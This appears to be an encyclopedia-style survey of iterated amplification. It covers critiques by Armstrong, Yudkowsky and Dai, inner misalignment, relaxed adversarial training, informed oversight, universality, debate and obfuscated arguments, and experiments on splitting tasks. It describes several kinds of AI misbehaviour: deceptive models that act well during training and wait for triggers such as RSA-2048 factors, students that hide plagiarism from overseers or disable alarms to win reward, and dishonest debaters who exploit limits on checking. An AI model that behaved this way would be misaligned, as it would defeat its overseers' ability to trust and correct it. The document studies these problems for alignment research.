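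Helpers also need context to behave well. A helper driving someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon, and the right decision depends on whether the bird is common or the last male of its species. But sending every helper the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work.

In later rounds, the person relies on the helpers to summarise the information and predict the results of each policy, so the helpers can steer the person towards almost any decision without telling a lie. A shared bias would be enough to do this, even if the helpers did not conspire.

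Armstrong describes how the loop could produce manipulative systems, which he calls "ghosts". If H asks many helpers for a plan and stops at the first plan H likes, distillation favours whatever gets H's approval fastest. After a few rounds, this may be skill at manipulating H. Checking for corrupted helpers can make this worse, since it favours helpers that look honest. Manipulation could also start with H, who might distrust the people in charge of later rounds and use the helpers to influence them, perhaps with good intentions. The next student would then learn to manipulate. Armstrong argues that without a clear destination, the loop takes a random walk through possible minds.

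Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had based his criticism on Cotra's outline, which left out corrigibility. The helpers are supposed to be trying to keep the user in control, which is meant to limit the drift. Dai added that H must be trying to do the same, which rules out a religious fanatic, and that corrigibility might be harder to learn than it seems. Armstrong answered that he had repeatedly tried and failed to make strong forms of corrigibility work, and that corrigibility does not resolve contradictions in human values. Christiano did not see why inconsistent values were a particular problem for corrigibility.

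Corrigibility addresses the random walk better than it addresses the ghosts. If helpers notice and correct drift, the changes from round to round are no longer random. But selection can favour manipulation even if no helper intends it, and the helpers meant to notice this have been through the same selection. Armstrong saw a more modest use for the scheme, in which people could run a limited number of rounds and use the resulting system to help them work out how to align more powerful ones.

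### Yudkowsky's challenge

In the 2018 exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky explains how aligned parts could form an unaligned whole. He adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. If the room understands Chinese although the person does not, the person's taste in food does not affect what the room orders from a restaurant. Similarly, a large group of good people could carry out a harmful plan that none of them understands.

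Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that takes a good understanding of calculus to invent. Suppose each member of the group works for one day, starts with only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky cannot see how the group could invent the method unless its members were mechanically running a program they did not understand, in which case their good intentions would not affect what the program did.

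Christiano agrees that aligned people can run an unaligned search. But he thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, not automatically from combining parts, and he hopes to build capable groups without introducing those pressures. He sees the dispute as being about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and suggests settling it with experiments on simpler tasks.

Yudkowsky finds exact imitation the most promising part of the scheme, since an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the person. But imitating something exactly can be harder than outperforming it. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but still cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky thinks a system that could imitate people perfectly would be a superintelligence, so developers would have to align it before they could use it to solve alignment.

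An imperfect copy might need less intelligence, but its safety would depend on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent. A copy that merely passed human inspection could have any flaw that people cannot detect. For example, if a developer asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, checking that it solves the cube is easy, but checking that it does not also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals is much harder.

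Christiano agrees that he cannot rely on perfect imitation. He relies instead on informed oversight to catch harmful side effects, and on separate methods to prevent rare, severe failures. He says that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how much human data an earlier idea would need. The idea was to train a million predictors of human behaviour and discard the dishonest ones by comparing them with real people. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that this would take at least 14 million samples, each taking a person a full day of thought. Christiano thought far fewer would be enough, but by then he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

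### Whether HCH is aligned

Even if every step works as intended, imitative amplification leads to HCH, and HCH may not be aligned. Hubinger is cautiously hopeful because the tree contains only people, whom the developers can choose and instruct. Ideally, its answers come from those people's deliberate reasoning and not from memetic selection, in which ideas become dominant because they spread easily. But the people may adopt a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

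The choice of people and the time they have both matter. Yudkowsky thinks a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. He is much less confident in a bureaucracy of less capable people who each work for a day, which was how he understood the practical version of the scheme.

An aligned HCH would not guarantee aligned students either, because real students only approximate it. According to Hubinger, reaching HCH would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

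### Inner misalignment

Armstrong had no real objection to the distillation step, since he thought only experiments could show whether it worked. Hubinger considers it a serious danger because of inner misalignment, where a model does well in training but pursues a different aim from the one it was trained to pursue.

Training selects for behaviour on the training questions, and different aims can produce the same behaviour there. A student model may write accurate transit assessments because it aims to inform the user, or only because accurate assessments get it through training. When the questions change, the second kind of student may remain just as skilled but use its skill for something else. Hubinger is especially concerned about a model that recognises it is in training and behaves well so that its developers will not change it.

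Hubinger's first safeguard is intermittent oversight. Whenever the loop moves on to a new teacher, a person working with copies of the current model inspects that model for signs of deception. This overseer is at least as strong as any teacher the student has imitated. But the student may have become stronger than its teacher by finding a more efficient way to do the same thing. Hiding a deceptive plan may also be easier than finding one, so he wants checks frequent enough to catch deception as it begins.

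He suggests that it may be easier to check for a property that rules out deception. One such property is that the student judges its answers only by how close they are to what HCH would say, and gives no weight to their effects on the world. Such a student would have no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later result. Researchers have since measured which traits real students inherit from their teachers, but these measurements could miss an aim that appears only in rare situations.

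### Preventing the worst failures

Good average performance offers little protection against a rare catastrophe, so Christiano looks for methods that would prevent malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful. These methods might still allow honest mistakes. He considers three approaches, which all assume that the overseer is smarter than the model and can recognise a malign failure when it sees one.

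In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes an attempt to build a highly reliable filter for descriptions of injuries in generated stories. But no search finds every such input. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 20th would take 12 days and the 30th would take 34 years. A widely used model could be used in many more situations than its developers searched.

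Verification would replace the search with a mathematical proof that no input causes a catastrophe. Large networks are currently too complex for this, and a proof also needs an exact definition of "catastrophe", which nobody has. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. The guarantee could then extend to a faster model in each round, but the trusted model for the first round would still have to come from somewhere else.

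Transparency means looking inside a model to see why it behaves as it does. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always do the work, so tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to be killed otherwise, and would escape if they could. A model's harmful behaviour must likewise draw on abilities it developed in training, so researchers may find warning signs by looking inside the model while it processes ordinary training data.

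Using what they find is risky, however, because developers who train away every fault they can see may be left with hidden ones. Christiano would treat a visible catastrophic fault as a near miss and seriously rework the project. He did not think any of the three methods was sufficient yet, but hoped they could work in combination. If none of them worked, he wrote, it would be doubtful whether machine learning systems could be aligned at all.

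### Relaxed adversarial training

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce during training. One example is the factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes whose factors nobody had published when the example was proposed. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those factors. An adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure, but the model could recognise the factors by quickly multiplying them. A simpler trigger could be the current date, since any date after training would signal that training is over.

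Ordinary testing gives some assurance if deployment resembles training. Suppose a model behaves acceptably for m training steps, each step is independent, and the developers initially considered every failure rate equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next n steps is n/(m + n + 1). After a million clean steps, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. These figures are too optimistic if the model can detect deployment and behave differently there.

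Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe a dangerous input without producing it. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, develops this into a method. The adversary proposes a description α, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The amplified overseer estimates how likely such an input is in deployment, and how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably if it received one. The model's risk is then approximately:

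max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

The adversary looks for the description of factors that gives the highest risk, and training penalises the model for that risk. For example, if the overseer expects the described factors to appear with probability 0.02, and thinks the model would then misbehave with probability 0.5, the risk is 0.01. Honest mistakes and doing nothing both count as acceptable, which should make the standard easier to meet. In imitative amplification, the student would train both to match the overseer's answers and to reduce the overseer's estimate of this risk.

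The overseer includes copies of the model it is judging, so a deceptive model could help approve itself. Hubinger proposes keeping earlier versions that the developers trust, using them to find when the problem began, and retraining from just before that point. This works only if the developers catch the problem before the model becomes able to deceive its overseer.

The overseer should also treat a model it cannot understand as risky. This protects against concealment, but the overseer could then reject every model, including the safe ones. Hubinger therefore thinks the hardest requirement is to find a safe model that is transparent enough for the overseer to verify its safety, without making it much weaker or more expensive to train. Developers might achieve this through better inspection tools, by rewarding transparency in training, or by designing networks with separate parts for knowledge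 and goals. With any of these methods, the overseer needs more information about the model than the model has about itself.

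## Theory: whether the overseer can judge what the model knows

An overseer that is better than its student at almost everything can still misjudge a piece of the student's work, because only the student went through the process that produced it.

### The copied picture and the guarded network

In Christiano's example of the copied picture, the student has to look at one picture and the overseer has to check them all. If there are a billion pictures, an overseer with 100 times the student's computing power still has far too little.

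The remedy is easy if the student's network looked at a particular painting while it drew, because developers can show the overseer that painting. But the student may have memorised the painting during training, in which case the only trace is somewhere in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

Wei Dai did not see why original art mattered enough to worry about. Christiano's other example has higher stakes. A user wants an AI system to defend a computer network and rewards it whenever the network seems to have escaped attack. Training then favours any action that convinces the user there was no attack, including disabling the alarms. Complete records of the network's traffic would not be enough to prevent this. An overseer can watch every bit cross an interface and learn almost nothing, because harmless-looking bits can do great damage.

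Both overseers lack informed oversight, which requires less than a full understanding of the student. For example, an overseer judging a picture doesn't need to know how the student mixed the colours, only that the picture was based on a certain painting. Christiano thinks reward-based training needs informed oversight to produce good behaviour at all, and that imitation needs it to catch a student that has acquired aims of its own.

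The student gets its extra knowledge from training, which adjusts its weights over a huge number of examples and can capture patterns that nobody has written down. Dai suspected that the overseer's main handicap was its lack of memory, since it starts every evaluation with the same knowledge, and he suggested giving it the training data. Christiano agreed that the problem isn't obviously hopeless if the overseer has the data, but he saw no guarantee that an overseer reasoning step by step would learn everything from it that the student had learned in training.

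Dai also asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action it did not understand. This rule would make the system less competitive, and Christiano doubted that it had a clear meaning. Every action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it does not, so there is no separate class of actions to reject.

Dai then proposed that the overseer ask itself how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the idea itself. The overseer would make mistakes, but presumably the same ones it makes when it acts for itself. Christiano replied that an overseer that works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why the plan works, unless it got lucky or found the plan through a very powerful search. It doesn't have that understanding when someone else gives it the plan.

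Dai's counterexample was a person with an unreliable attack detector who tries many defences. One of them happens to fool the detector, and the person keeps using it because it seems to work. Christiano had already accepted that people cannot do without the reasoning "things like this have worked before", and that it carries the same risk. The problem therefore affects people as well as AI students. It arises whenever someone selects actions by results they cannot fully check, and reinforcement learning does this on a very large scale.

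### Paying for explanations

If the student knows something the overseer doesn't, the overseer could reward it for explaining. Christiano suggested training the student to choose an action and an explanation together. Its reward would be the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how much the explanation revealed about that action.

The two parts of this reward can conflict. Suppose an original picture earns a rating of 0.8. A copy earns 0.9 if the overseer thinks it is original and 0.2 if the overseer knows it is a copy, and a full explanation of the copying earns a bonus of 0.5. A student that copies and explains the copying receives 0.7, while one that copies without explaining it receives 0.9. The student therefore learns to withhold the explanations the overseer most needs. It may also learn to prefer actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good.

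William Saunders, who also writes as William_S, suggested a way to remove the conflict. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), has the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, but in the light of every earlier explanation. The bonus covers only information that is new to the overseer. With the same numbers, and ignoring any bonus for explaining an original picture, the rewards become:

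| The student's choice | Original scheme | Saunders's scheme, first time | Saunders's scheme, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and keep quiet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Copy and explain | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Draw an original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The student now does best by revealing the trick the first time. After that, the overseer knows what to look for, and drawing an original picture becomes the best choice. Hiding the trick for later doesn't increase the student's reward, because each action is a separate episode and is rewarded on its own.

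The last column assumes that the overseer can generalise. An explanation that exposes one copied painting is of little use if the student can copy another, so the overseer has to learn to recognise copying in general, perhaps by looking for signs of it in a record of the student's computation.

Saunders lists other weaknesses. Each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which gives the student few chances to learn how to explain. Explaining a deception may be harder than carrying it out, so the student could deceive the overseer for a period without anyone being able to detect it. The scheme also does nothing about deceptions that no general explanation would expose.

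It also gives a high reward for the first offence. A developer can tolerate one plagiarised picture, but a single backdoor in a computer network may cause a disaster. In such cases, the overseer would have to judge proposals before anyone carried them out, without seeing their early effects.

Christiano doubted that explanations could be enough. Some of what a student knows comes from complicated patterns in its training data, and a hint may not be able to convey them to the overseer.

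### Universality

Informed oversight requires an overseer that knows everything the student knows, which is hard to define precisely. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) tries to define it. The definition can't require the overseer to hold every true belief that any program holds, because if one trivial program answers "yes" to an unsolved problem in mathematics and another answers "no", one of them is right by luck. Christiano therefore bases the definition on whose beliefs an observer would trust.

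Call the student's computation C and the overseer A[C]. The overseer may have more resources than C, but ideally only slightly more. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the overseer's estimates, 𝔼² for the student's, and 𝔼 for those of an observer, such as the developer. The overseer's beliefs dominate the student's if, for every bounded quantity X:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here Φ is any simple fact about what the overseer and the student believe. The equation means that once the observer learns Φ, their best guess at X equals their best guess at the overseer's estimate of X.

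For example, suppose the overseer estimates a 90% chance that a network gets through the week without a break-in, while the student's behaviour implies 20%. If the overseer dominates the student, an observer who hears both estimates should settle on 90%. If the student's estimate lowers the observer's confidence at all, the observer must think the student may know something the overseer has missed.

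The overseer's beliefs are the answers it gives when asked. A student might not answer honestly, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from what it does. For instance, an observer can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which lines of play it considers lost. The interpretation must not supply the knowledge it ascribes. A program that answers "yes" to every question does not know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it gives the right answer. Christiano calls a family of overseers "ascription universal" if, for every computation C, the overseer A[C] dominates all the beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to C.

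A universal overseer would solve the informed oversight problem. Let U(a) be how good an action really is, and suppose the overseer gives the reward r(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)], its expectation of U(a). If the student picks a₁ over a₂ because a₁ gets a higher reward, then the overseer expects a₁ to be better. The observer trusts the overseer's beliefs over the student's and over their own, so the observer must expect a₁ to be better too. In the picture example, if the student knows it has copied, the overseer also knows and can reduce the reward. The argument assumes that the student always picks the action with the higher reward, which may not hold in situations unlike its training.

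Christiano's definition makes trust relative to an observer, and one commenter pointed out that the observer might have just thought of a random number. No overseer could know that number, so the equation would fail. Christiano accepted that his definition requires the overseer to know every particular fact the observer knows, and hoped that someone would find a better definition. Another objection was that nobody can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano's definition avoids choosing a single interpretation, but he admits that its most informal part is what counts as a "reasonable" interpretation.

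The observer's trust can also be misplaced, since an overseer that won it with convincing but invalid arguments could still satisfy the equation. Christiano settles for a subjective guarantee because it would at least remove the reason for expecting a particular disaster. For example, if a student designs a computer with a backdoor, the observer should expect a universal overseer to know about any backdoor that will actually work. The student might still succeed by luck if its design relies on an assumption the overseer considered silly.

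It is unclear whether any real overseer could meet this standard. Christiano considers several kinds of program that training might produce because they predict well. One kind makes deductions from explicit rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with access to the training data can check how well the rules explain the data, learn to trust them and follow the same deductions.

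A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains much information about them, but only as the positions of atoms. The overseer needs a rule for translating arrangements of atoms into facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding this rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

Christiano's hardest case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers, subject to certain constraints, and reading off one entry. The forecasts are good, so the other entries probably contain information about the world too, but nobody has labelled them. The overseer would have to guess what each one stands for and then find evidence for the guess. Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably do this, though he called the discussion speculative. He worried more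 about methods like this, which work for no reason anyone can explain, than about agents that design new agents. When an agent designs another, an overseer that understands the designer also understands why it trusts its creation.

All this concerns idealised overseers. In practice, the overseer would inspect the student's weights, its internal activity and individual training examples. Christiano thought none of the practical versions he listed would be universal without further mechanisms.

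Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* treats the idea as a definition of honesty, under which a system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs an observer could ascribe to it. A student may contain the results of reasoning that it no longer does. Suppose an earlier version searched for opportunities to betray its users, and training reduced what it found to a table of automatic responses. The table contains no beliefs about betrayal, so an overseer could have all the information in the student's beliefs and still miss the danger. The overseer therefore has to be better informed than the whole training process, as well as the finished student.

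### When training finds the flaw

Wei Dai's security objection, that training can exploit a flaw in the overseer without the student intending to, leads to the same requirement.

One participant in the discussion described a deliberate attack, in which a student searches for plans that serve a malicious goal but look good to the overseer. Dai answered that further training should remove the malicious goal, because a similar student with slightly more interest in looking good and slightly less in the malicious goal would score higher. He was worried about the student that would remain. It would be under intense pressure to look good, and he expected that pressure to reliably trigger faults in the overseer's evaluation.

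Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and gave several replies. One assumes that training changes the model gradually. Let Mᵢ be the model at step i, and suppose a flaw takes at least r steps to develop. An overseer built from copies of Mᵢ can then inspect every model from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁, and if it finds an attack developing, developers can retrain from just before it began.

The overseer could find the first flawed model in the series without inspecting every one. It could check the middle model, discard the half that cannot contain the first flawed one, and repeat. A thousand models would take about ten inspections. This works only if every model after the first flawed one also fails inspection. The search could miss a flaw that appeared and later disappeared.

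Hubinger also thought the overseer did not need to be right about every model. If the overseer was unsure about a model, developers could retrain that model to be easier to understand. He expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model, so the most dangerous attacks would come from the model.

Dai answered that a crude process could find attacks by trying enough possibilities if it had far more computing power than the model. He added that the model and its overseer would not be very intelligent in the early rounds, and that better training methods might jump straight to a solution instead of approaching it gradually. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if that happened, and that early overseers would rely on a person with good tools for inspecting simple models. When Dai asked what "looking for attacks" would involve, Hubinger replied that this was the hard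 part and still a very open question.

It then emerged that they had been discussing different schemes. Hubinger had imitative amplification in mind, where training reduces the average difference between the answers of the student, M, and its amplified overseer, Amp(M), over a set of questions x:

L = 𝔼ₓ[‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖]

Hubinger uses a separate signal to keep the student transparent, so only that signal can be gamed. Dai said this made him much more optimistic. But he understood that Christiano and Ought planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers as well, which would let training exploit any weakness in how the overseer rated them. Hubinger thought inspecting the student's internal workings could still help reveal whether high ratings came from good answers or from tricks.

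Dai's objection succeeds against any scheme that looks only at what the student knows or intends. *Towards formalizing universality* contains a possible reply. Christiano notes there that the overseer could be universal with respect to the whole process, including the selection of the student. The overseer would then know which tricks the selection had favoured. But this standard is much harder to meet, because a long training run takes far more computation than running a single student.

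Hubinger's reply shows that gradual training gives developers repeated chances to catch a flaw, but not that any of the overseers would recognise it. If the flaw came from the person at the start of the loop, every earlier overseer might share it, and retraining from an earlier model could reproduce it.

### Obfuscated arguments

An overseer might do better if a second model had an incentive to point out what the first was hiding. In AI safety via debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person judges which has the better case. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that debate was closely related to iterated amplification. Both methods break a question into subquestions. Amplification answers all of them, while a debate can follow only the disputed one at each level. If every question splits into ten and there are six levels, there are a million questions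 at the bottom level, and the debaters reach one of them in six steps.

Debates need such shortcuts because an argument that a person can check may be far longer than one that an AI system can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the longer version can be impossible to write out even when the AI's version is short. If the length is squared, for instance, an argument of a million steps becomes one of a trillion. The hope is that the debaters will use the short version to find the part of the long version that matters.

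This works if the honest debater can find the faulty step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent that, and calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater gives a long, complex argument for a false conclusion. The argument must contain an error, but neither debater knows where, so the honest debater cannot point to it and the dishonest debater can truthfully say that it doesn't know of one.

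For example, quick tests can show that a large number such as RSA-2048 is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these 1,000 assertions is false but has no practical way to tell which one. If it picks a range at random, it has a 0.1% chance of being right. Here it could show the judge the quick test instead, but on harder questions the judge may not be able to follow its reason for knowing the answer.

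A summary from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as an imbalance in computation. The dishonest debater can mislead the judge with little effort, but the honest debater would have to solve a problem that is far too hard in order to expose the deception.

The same difficulty affects amplification when an overseer checks a student's argument by giving each helper one step. If 1,000 helpers each report that their step is almost certainly sound, the overseer may accept the argument, even if a helper who saw the whole conclusion would know it was false. Adding helpers would not solve this, because none of them can tell where the error lies from the information they have. Informed oversight would not expose the error either, because the student need not be hiding anything.

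### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. A prover model divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator model estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

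In the example of the 1,000 ranges, the estimator can say that each range has a 99.9% chance of being empty. It doesn't have to name the false assertion. The prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. Leaving aside a weight that depends on the round, the prover's gain from a challenge is:

A × (t − p)

where p is the estimate, t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and A is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high". If the prover doesn't know where the factor is, a challenge of "too low" has an expected gain of:

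0.999 × (1 − 0.999) + 0.001 × (0 − 0.999) = 0

A challenge of "too high" also has an expected gain of zero, so the prover can no longer profit from an error it cannot locate. If it knows which range contains the factor, it can win that challenge, but only by revealing where its argument fails.

The estimator's probabilities can be wrong, as long as the prover cannot find a pattern in the mistakes. The proof compares the prover's expected gain when the answers are the true ones with its expected gain when they are drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. If the two always differ by less than a small amount, δ, the prover gains almost nothing in any one round, though these small gains can add up over the whole debate.

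The guarantee for honest provers depends on an assumption called stability: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. Suppose an honest prover gives a correct argument with 1,000 essential steps, and the estimator assigns each a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a correct argument looks more likely to be wrong than right. The prover can challenge any step but gains very little by doing so, because each estimate is too low by only 0.001. Such small errors would not overturn a conclusion supported by several separate lines of evidence.

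Under this assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. That removes the imbalance for stable arguments, but the method may fail to establish some true conclusions whose only supporting arguments are long and fragile. Nobody knows how many important questions depend on such arguments. An overseer could treat them as unproven, which is safer than accepting false ones, but a student trained this way would be less useful.

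Researchers who discussed the result also pointed out that proving an efficient estimator exists does not show that training will find it. If the estimator learned to be slightly overconfident about a certain kind of claim, the prover could exploit this pattern, so the method's practical value depends on how much training it takes to remove such patterns.

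## Experiments on splitting tasks: algorithms, human teams and book summaries

Iterated amplification needs tasks that split into pieces a weaker helper can handle. Researchers have used algorithmic puzzles, teams of people who each see part of a problem, and summaries of whole books to test how well tasks split.

### Five puzzles with a programmed overseer

Christiano and colleagues first wanted to know whether a model could learn through iterated amplification at all. The target answers come from a system that includes the student, so unlike in ordinary supervised training, they change as the student learns, and early mistakes might compound. The 2018 paper therefore used five puzzles whose true answers a program can compute. The researchers kept those answers out of the amplification training and used them to grade the student and to train a second model for comparison.

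Each puzzle comes with a set of facts, such as a list of the links in a network. The student, X, reads all of them. H never does, but it can ask "primitive" questions, which look up a single fact and always get a correct reply. H was a short program, not a person, and it split the questions like this:

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k shuffles? | Shuffle half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
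| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
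| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Four processes ran at the same time:

1. H answered a sample of questions with the help of X, leaving a record of every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. The predictor, H′, trained on these records to do what H would do.
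3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with the help of X.
4. X trained on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H′ had to keep learning until the end because X's replies kept changing and H′ had to predict how H would react to them. H′ got help from an average of X over recent training, which seemed to make the process steadier.

### One question, step by step

A permutation, σ, shuffles a set of numbers by sending each one to a new place. The question σ¹³(x) asks where x ends up after 13 shuffles. H knows two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

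σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, the second rule gives:

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

Suppose σ moves eight numbers around the cycle 1 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 2 → 6 → 4 → 7 → 1, and H has to find σ¹³(1). H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 4, then asks for σ⁶(4) and gets 2. Finally, H looks up σ(2), which is a primitive question, and gets 6. X then trains to answer "6" directly when asked for σ¹³(1).

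This works only if X can already find sixth powers. X learns those from answers in which H used third powers, and H can find a third power with three lookups and no help. So X can learn powers 2 and 3 first, then 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. Distillation reduces the number of lookups because it lets X skip the steps of the recursion. Running the whole recursion every time would still take 13 lookups for σ¹³, as many as tracing the circle by hand.

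Now suppose X gets 98% of sixth powers right and its errors are independent. H needs two of them, so its answer is right about 96% of the time:

0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604

If X copied these answers perfectly and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall to about 92% for the 26th power and 85% for the 52nd. Christiano and colleagues observed this kind of loss. X was always a little less accurate than its teacher, and the teacher at each level was a little less accurate than X at the level below.

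The losses did not accumulate, however, because the lower levels kept improving. Accuracy on squares and cubes, which H can compute from lookups alone, quickly approached 100%, and the higher powers followed. This result is more encouraging than the argument about small losses in each round, but it depends on those lookups. Every chain of answers ends in facts that H can check, and few of the questions people care about rest on facts that are as easy to check.

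In the shortest-path puzzle, H follows a rule that only has to improve X's guesses slightly, rather than splitting the task cleanly into parts. To find the first step from x to y, H asks X for a suggestion and then gets an alternative, which is either another suggestion or a random neighbour of x. If both are neighbours of x, H asks X for their distances to y and keeps the one closer to y. This helps very little early in training, because X has not yet learned any distances. But H can see when two points are directly linked, so X learns distances of one, which help it estimate distances of two, and so on.

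### What the loop cost

During training, the maximum puzzle size grew from 8 to 64 (for permutations, size is the number of elements to shuffle). It went up whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of its teacher's answers. Half the training questions came from the current maximum size and the rest from a spread of sizes up to it. Since the 85% threshold measured agreement with the teacher, the curriculum used no true answers. The comparison model needed a curriculum too.

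X learned to solve all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than the model trained on true answers. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing the training answers takes roughly as much computation as learning from them. Each answer takes between three and ten calls to X and H′ to produce, and X trains on it about ten times.

The comparison model needed tens of millions of examples with true answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. Halving an exponent is simple enough that H′ could learn it from a few thousand records. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because the way a person splits a messy problem is much harder to predict. They still think learning how to split a task will usually be easier than learning the whole task from examples.

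They also list what the experiment left out. A program split the tasks, so the results give no evidence on whether people can split interesting tasks, or whether a model could learn how people do it. The puzzles had true answers, X learned by copying rather than from a learned reward, and the designers could easily choose training questions that covered every subquestion H would ask. For an open-ended task, somebody would have to work out what those subquestions are.

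The experiment therefore showed only that the loop can be stable and need only a manageable amount of computation when somebody has written down a correct method of splitting the task.

### A faulty overseer

H never made a mistake in these puzzles. With funding and advice from Christiano, Richard Möhn extended William Saunders's working version of the 2018 code to make H fail some of the time. He wanted to know whether the loop makes such failures more or less common, and so whether it needs the separate repair step that Christiano calls reliability amplification.

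In an early test with a tiny model on easy questions, the student became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. This can happen when errors are random. If an overseer gives the right answer 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% over many wrong ones, a student that always gives the most likely answer will be right more often than the overseer, so distillation corrects some of the errors. If the overseer instead mishandled every odd power in the same way, the wrong answer would be the most likely one and the student would learn it.

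Möhn acknowledged that most of his other results either confirmed how the code behaved or were useless because of his own mistakes. His encouraging result came from the easier case, in which a student averages over an overseer's faults. His main aim was to repeat the work with reinforcement learning, where the student could seek out those faults instead. He adapted the code for this, but left alignment research in 2020 before writing the paper he had planned.

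### Programming in relay

Ought was founded partly to find out whether people can do what the programmed H did. Ought (2018) called the subject factored cognition, which means answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for individuals who do not know the big picture. Its web app, Mosaic, made participants work in a tree of questions and subquestions. Ought (2018) also ran a project called Relay to see what strategies people would come up with without a tree.

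*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which the first player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, writing code in a shared editor and notes in a shared document. The next player, who had not seen the problem before, took over the code and notes for another ten minutes. The chain continued until somebody computed the right answer. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper.

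The problems came from Project Euler, a website where a typical question is how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of positive integers. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

Players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each. One person working alone could have solved many of the problems in that time. But the time was unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not carefully compare relay with solo work, and most players had little practice. They conclude only that relay is "probably less efficient" for beginners on problems of this kind.

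The longest chain, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, passed through 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code set the first digit of a number wrongly, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Finding a bug required understanding both the problem and the code, which nobody could do in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts ended with an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million.

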